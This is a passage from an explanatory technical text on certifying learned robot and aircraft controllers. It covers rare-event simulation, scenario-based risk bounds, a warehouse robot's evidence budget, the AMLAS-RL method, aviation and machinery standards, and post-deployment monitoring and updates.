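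An Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 illustrates the problem. Other tanks still held plenty of fuel, but a faulty control computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level independently, but whether its alarm reached the pilots depended on the control computers, because the warning system ignored the alarm unless both had failed.

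A filter can also cause harm by acting when it should not. On an Airbus A300 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset. The aircraft was stalling and was actually rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' displays as they tried to recover. An unnecessary stop usually delays a warehouse robot by only a few seconds, but it could be very dangerous for a drone or a humanoid, so designers of those robots need a separate limit on false interventions.

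### Simulating rare events

A simulator can run far more demands than a physical robot, but ordinary simulation is still slow when failures are rare. Suppose the cart crashes only when the floor is wet and a person steps out late, and in only 20% of those cases. If the two conditions are independent and each occurs on one demand in 1,000, the cart crashes on average once in five million demands.

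*Importance sampling* makes the rare conditions common and then corrects for the change. The engineer could simulate each condition on half of the demands, so that both occur together on a quarter of them. Each of those runs then counts for only

$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.5}\right)^2=4\times10^{-6}$$

of an ordinary run. In 10,000 runs, about 500 would crash, which gives an estimate of $500\times4\times10^{-6}/10{,}000$, or one in five million. The statistical error is only about 4%.

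In another method, called *splitting*, the simulator saves its state whenever the cart comes unusually close to a person, then starts many new runs from that state. If one run in 100 reaches a near miss, one near miss in 100 becomes a very near miss, and one very near miss in 100 becomes a crash, the crash probability is one in a million. The engineer can estimate each of the three probabilities with a few thousand runs.

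Both methods reduce computing time, but they don't make the simulator more accurate. If people are ten times as likely to step out late when the floor is wet, because they are hurrying in from the rain, the true crash rate in the example is ten times the estimate. Neither method will reveal a crash caused by something the simulator leaves out, such as a reflective safety vest that interferes with the camera.

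### Bounds from sampled scenarios

Scenario-based methods use sampled runs to choose a safe region or controller, then bound the probability that a new run will violate the requirement. Because the same runs serve for both choosing and testing, the bound has to allow for the number of adjustable parameters. A theorem used in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* guarantees a violation probability of at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, if

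$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\delta$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $d$ the number of parameters and $k$ the number of violating runs that the method sets aside. With one parameter and no violations, this reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\delta$, which is the 3/n rule when $\delta=0.05$. With 1,000 clean runs and 99.9% confidence, the bound is about 0.7% for one parameter and just over 2% for ten.

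The paper's own results are much looser. With 1,000 runs and the same confidence setting, its upper bounds on the violation probability were 18% for a simulated four-legged robot and 15% for a cart balancing a pole, even after extra training designed to tighten them. Bounds like these can help compare policies, but they are far too high for a robot that works near people.

The theorem also requires that the sampled runs represent those in service. The paper calls this assumption "trivial", but for a physical machine it may be the hardest to meet. If no situation is more than $w$ times as common in service as in the sample, the violation probability in service is at most $w\varepsilon$. A bound of 0.7% measured in a quiet warehouse becomes 3.5% if crowded aisles are five times as common after delivery. If the sample contained no crowded aisles, no finite $w$ exists and the bound gives no guarantee.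 *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes the same problem for guarantees about reward, which can become meaningless when recorded data cover too little of what the policy will encounter.

### An evidence budget for a warehouse robot

A team can use these methods together by dividing the tolerated risk among the ways a collision could happen. As an illustration, suppose 100 warehouse robots each work 4,000 hours a year, and the operator accepts at most one collision with a person per million robot-hours, or one every two and a half years across the fleet. If each robot faces a demand, meaning a person stepping into its path, about once every 100 hours, the limit is 100 collisions per million demands.

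| Cause of a collision | Limit per million demands | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The policy and the filter both fail | 10 | 3,000 clean simulated demands with the filter off, and at most a 1% chance that the filter is flawed |
| All the sensors miss the person | 40 | 75,000 clean trials on physical robots |
| The brakes are weaker than assumed | 20 | Weak brakes on at most 1 demand in 500, and full braking needed on at most 1 in 100 |
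| The person moves faster than assumed | 20 | 150,000 recorded approaches, none above the assumed speed |
| The computer is late and the watchdog fails | 10 | A late result on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and a watchdog that fails at most 1 time in 100 |

Ten robots, each running one trial a minute, could finish the 75,000 sensor trials in about three working weeks. The lighting, clothing and angle of approach have to vary, because repeating one easy trial 75,000 times would add almost no evidence. Cameras could record the 150,000 approaches before any robot arrives, although people may move differently once robots are there.

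The brake and watchdog rows multiply two probabilities, which is valid only if the events are independent. A crowded aisle could break that assumption by both slowing the computer and making people more likely to step out. The team should test such combinations directly.

The confidence required for each limit should also depend on how many limits there are. The table contains seven that depend on test data. If each holds with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 35%. Requiring 99% confidence for each lowers that maximum to 7% but takes about 50% more trials.

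After launch, a year without a collision would give the fleet 400,000 hours of operation and an upper bound of 7.5 collisions per million hours. Confirming the target from collision data alone would take seven and a half years. But that first year would also include about 4,000 demands, and the logs would record how often the policy proposed a dangerous action, how hard each robot had to brake and how fast people moved, so the team could check most of the rows long before the total.

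The budget also limits what the team has to repeat after a change. A retrained policy needs new simulated demands, a new floor needs new brake tests, and a new camera needs new sensor trials. The team can also use the budget to see where more work would help most. Cutting the chance of a flawed filter from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total from 100 to 91 per million demands, while halving the number of people the sensors miss would lower it to 80.

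## Approval and monitoring under standards and law

Before the warehouse robots work near people, someone outside the development team usually has to accept the evidence behind the budget. That might be an aviation authority, a testing company, an insurer or the customer's safety department. They judge a particular machine in a particular use, so a theorem about a model can only be part of the evidence they require.

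### Where a proof fits in a safety case

Developers usually present their evidence as a *safety case*. According to *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), this is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The argument starts with a claim about the whole machine and divides it into smaller claims until a test, calculation or record can support each one.

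For the warehouse robots, the main claim might be that they hit a person at most once per million robot-hours on dry floors and within their load limit. It could rest on these smaller claims:

- The filter accepts only actions after which the robot can still stop in time, as long as its assumptions hold.
- The brakes, sensors and people break those assumptions no more often than the budget allows.
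- The installed program follows the proved rule and meets its deadlines.
- The policy would rarely cause a collision even without the filter.
- The operator will notice if any of this changes.

The proof establishes the claim about the filter. The rest depends on measurements, tests and the operator's procedures.

### A worked example without a filter

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt the AMLAS method to reinforcement learning and call the result AMLAS-RL. The University of York team divides the work into six stages, each of which adds a piece of the argument:

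1. Decide which safety requirements the learned component is responsible for.
2. Write them in a form that its engineers can implement.
3. Plan the training, the developers' own tests and a separate verification. This replaces the fixed datasets of ordinary machine learning, because a reinforcement learner generates its data by acting.
4. Train the policy and record the design choices, including the reward.
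5. Have an independent team verify it, using a plan the developers have not seen.
6. Install it in the full system and test that.

If a requirement fails, the team returns to an earlier stage. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in eight unsafe zones.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Independent tests, random starts | Independent tests, starts near the obstacle |
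|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

In the developers' tests, the vehicle seemed to satisfy every requirement. But when the independent team started 250 missions close to the obstacle, the vehicle missed two of the three targets. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to stage 3, so their example ends with the vehicle not ready. This result supports keeping the verification plan secret from the developers.

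A strict reviewer could have objected sooner. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the team compared it with the average of 15.94, which is compatible with many missions above 20. The measured success rate of 60.2% is also too close to its target to establish that the vehicle meets it. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would score at least that high in 1,000 trials about one time in twelve.

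The paper also swaps two codes in the formulas written for the verification software. It defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as reaching the goal, but the requirements reverse them. Read literally, the formulas require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. The reported results show that the team checked the intended requirements, so the swap is probably an error in the write-up. But verification software would accept such a formula, so someone other than its author should read the specification.

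### The same stages with a filter

The York vehicle has no safety filter. Imrie and colleagues mention overriding unsafe actions only as something the team might add if the vehicle failed during deployment. It makes more sense to decide at stage 1 whether to include a filter, because a filter changes what the learned component is responsible for.

For the warehouse robot, the team can make the filter responsible for stopping in time and the policy responsible for delivering goods without relying on the filter too often. The filter is a short conventional program, so established software methods apply to it. AMLAS-RL then covers the policy, which needs its own requirement at stage 2. That requirement comes from the evidence budget, which allows the policy alone to cause a collision on at most 1 demand in 1,000.

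At stage 3, the verification plan has to include runs with the filter switched off, and the training plan has to state whether the policy is trained with it on. At stage 4, the development log should record which action entered the training data whenever the filter intervened. Stage 5 produces separate results for the policy without the filter and for the filter paired with a deliberately bad policy. Stage 6 tests the whole robot, including its brakes, message delays and watchdog.

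If a team relies only on the filter for its safety argument and accepts any policy, nothing would reduce the 1% chance that the filter is flawed.

### Aircraft

Civil aviation has no finished standard for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and approval of controllers that keep learning in flight is further away.

In the United States, the main public plan is the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in July 2024. It separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which continues to change. A frozen policy would count as learned AI. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI because they require a manufacturer to show that equipment does its job and that any failures are acceptably controlled.

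The difficulty is finding methods to show this. Aircraft engineers normally trace software back to written requirements, which nobody can do for thousands of neural network weights. AI that keeps learning in operation is even harder to assess, because an authority cannot examine every version and would have to evaluate the learning process itself. The FAA gives this kind of AI a lower priority and expected it to remain in early research for more than three years.

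The agency wants to gain experience with low-risk functions first. Aviation engineers give each function a *design assurance level*, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no safety effect. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a level D case from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, in which a small neural network suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. Collins documented the network, its permitted conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could show compliance. This is a useful precedent, but the network only advises the pilot and does not fly the aircraft.

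Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, started with general rules instead. Its proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, covers systems that learn from datasets. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a later extension is due to cover reinforcement learning. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a concept paper with draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations with no person present, which was open for comment until 12 August. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will at first accept only offline supervised learning, and not in components at levels A or B.

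The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In their presentation on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee limits the first issue to supervised models that do not change in service, at level C or below, and leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target date has slipped from June to 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft and gives June 2027 as the due date for an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require.

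A frozen policy behind a filter may have another route to approval. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during design. Its scope requires the run-time assurance components to meet the level that the safety assessment demands, so the burden moves to them. If the policy could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and backup would probably need level A evidence. A central part of that evidence would be a proof that the backup works from every state where the monitor might switch to it.

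An industry standard does not oblige an authority to agree. The FAA still lists run-time assurance as a research topic and wants answers to three questions:

- Did the designers build the monitor's model correctly?
- How confident can anyone be that the backup is safe?
- If the backup can guarantee safety, why not use it all the time?

The learned controller is easy to justify for the cart, because the backup only brakes and can't make deliveries on its own. It is much harder to justify for an aircraft whose backup flies almost as well, and there it may not be worth the extra risk.

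The FAA and NASA are also exploring a more flexible form of argument based on *intent*, *correctness* and *innocuity*. Roughly, the specification must describe the right behaviour, the system must follow it, and anything the system does beyond it must be harmless. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A hard guarantee on a filter addresses innocuity directly, because unexpected actions by the policy cannot take the machine out of the safe set while the assumptions hold.

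*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, examines run-time assurance among other methods but still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

### Machinery and industrial robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can certify many machines themselves, but they must involve an approved independent body for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same applies to learned safety functions built into a machine.

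The rule depends on whether the learned part performs a safety function. A learned filter such as FAITH would, because its purpose is to prevent harm. A policy behind a conventional filter might not, if the filter can prevent harm whatever the policy does. It is somewhat unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that is frozen before sale, so a manufacturer that relies on such a network for safety should raise the question with an approved body early.

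The Regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must make it possible to correct the machine at all times, and to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. An invariance proof could directly support the claim that a machine stays within its movement space.

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots and the workplaces built around them. It sets requirements for safety functions such as stopping and limiting speed, and now includes guidance on robots that share space with people. Evidence under this standard covers how reliably those functions work and includes measurements of stopping performance and contact forces. A certificate for the robot arm alone is not enough, because the tool, the load and the layout of the workplace can each create new hazards.

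The international report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI, distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that could only affect one indirectly and AI that cannot affect one at all. It also classifies AI by whether existing safety standards, alone or with additional measures, can cover it. Separating the policy from the filter helps with both classifications, provided the policy cannot affect safety by interfering with the filter, for example by overloading its processor. The report is guidance, so manufacturers cannot claim compliance with it as they can with a standard that sets requirements.

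### Road vehicles

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal rules, and no federal agency approves a driving policy before sale. States can require permits for driverless operation. The EU approves automated driving systems before sale, after testing them and auditing the manufacturer's safety management.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a voluntary standard for autonomous products. It requires a safety case with independent assessment and lists the topics the case has to address. It does not prescribe a number of test miles or a particular kind of proof, so a developer could use reinforcement learning but would have to justify it. Because of this flexibility, two cases can both address every topic and still differ greatly in quality.

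ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers requirements, data, design, testing and operation for AI in road vehicles. It works alongside existing standards on hazards caused by faults and by functions that are inadequate even without a fault. A proof for a braking filter would support part of the safety argument, but the developer would still have to show that the camera recognises cyclists.

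### What counts as evidence

| Framework | Main evidence | Use for a safety proof |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 draft | A controlled development process and measured performance | Cannot bring reinforcement learning into the first issue |
| EASA proposals | Data, learning process, tests and human oversight | Formal analysis of networks is under study as a way to show compliance |
| ASTM F3269 | Independent protection developed to the required level | Shows that the monitor switches early enough and the backup succeeds |
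| EU Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment, with outside examination for learned safety functions | Supports the claim that the machine stays within its limits |
| ISO 10218 | Tested safety functions and a checked workplace | Supports speed limits and separation distances |
| UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument drawing on process, tests and field data | Supports individual claims in the argument |

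A proof alone does not satisfy any of these frameworks. A team should probably start with independent protection, because it fits most of them and the evidence for it remains valid after retraining.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Approval depends on conditions that can change afterwards. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. For a provably safe system, the assumptions stated in the proof already provide the list of things to monitor.

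Each assumption needs an alarm that goes off before the assumption fails. Suppose the filter assumes that every robot can brake at 3 m/s² or more, and daily tests show that the weakest robot brakes at 3.6 m/s² and loses 0.1 m/s² each month. An alarm set at 3.2 m/s² would go off after four months, leaving two months to replace the brake pads.

The same applies to the policy. At the limit set in the evidence budget, the fleet's policy would cause about four collisions a year without the filter. The operator can replay logged demands in a simulator with the filter off. If four replays in one month end in a collision, either the policy or its surroundings have probably changed. At the permitted rate, four or more collisions would occur in about one month in 2,500.

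A falling intervention rate also deserves attention. It may mean that the policy has improved, or that the filter has stopped receiving the data that would make it intervene.

### Logs and incident reports

Imrie and colleagues point out that an error log for reinforcement learning has to contain sequences of states, because the decision that caused a failure may come well before the failure. For a cart that brakes too late, the useful record might begin several seconds earlier, when the policy chose a route behind a shelf. The log should include the same actions and margins as the hardware trial records, along with the versions of the policy, filter and settings.

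Operators should report both injuries and near misses internally, since injuries are too rare to give early warning. The law defines which incidents operators must report to an authority and by when. These rules differ by industry and country, and operators have to know them before the first incident.

A case from San Francisco shows why outsiders need the original data. In October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety agency left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty.

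Customers therefore have reason to check a company's claims about its safety programme. They can ask for the safety case for the exact version on sale, the reviewer's name and unresolved objections, and the definition of each published statistic. They can also ask when the programme last delayed or stopped a release. A company that cannot give an example may have been careful from the start, or its programme may have no power to delay or stop a release.

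### Updates

The FAA would let a manufacturer collect data in service and retrain a learned system offline, but each new version would need its own safety assurance, which limits how often the system can be updated. Under that rule, BCOOLER's daily retraining would require 365 assurance exercises a year.

Changing the computer that runs a learned policy can matter as much as changing the policy itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, any change to the platform that runs the network requires an analysis of which evidence to renew, so earlier approval does not carry over automatically. The requirement is sensible given how differently the sabotaged networks behaved at another numerical precision.

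For the warehouse fleet, a new policy could run first in shadow mode, then on a few robots in a quiet area, and then on the rest. The operator should keep the previous version ready to reinstall, and the robots should reject any file that lacks a valid digital signature. Changes to the filter need stricter control because the whole safety case depends on it. Loosening the filter to reduce unnecessary stops changes that case, even if the developer edits only one number.

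### Withdrawing authority

The operator has to decide in advance who can take control from the policy and on what grounds. Because a flaw in the filter affects the whole fleet, the person on duty needs the authority to stop every robot without waiting for approval.

Stopping is often the right response for a cart, but not for an aircraft in flight or a humanoid in mid-stride. A driverless car that stops on a railway crossing increases the danger. Even the warehouse robots could block a fire exit if they all stopped where they were. The Cruise car, however, had already stopped, and it caused further injury when it tried to reach a safer place.

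The safest response therefore depends on the state of the machine and what it can still sense. A designer can prepare several responses, such as lowering the speed limit, finishing the current trip without accepting another, returning control to the old controller, and stopping at once. Each needs its own trigger and tests. In the warehouse, a robot with a weakening brake could drive to the workshop at walking pace. If a flaw in the filter is suspected, every robot could be halted, but a person would first take direct control of any in front of an exit and move them clear.
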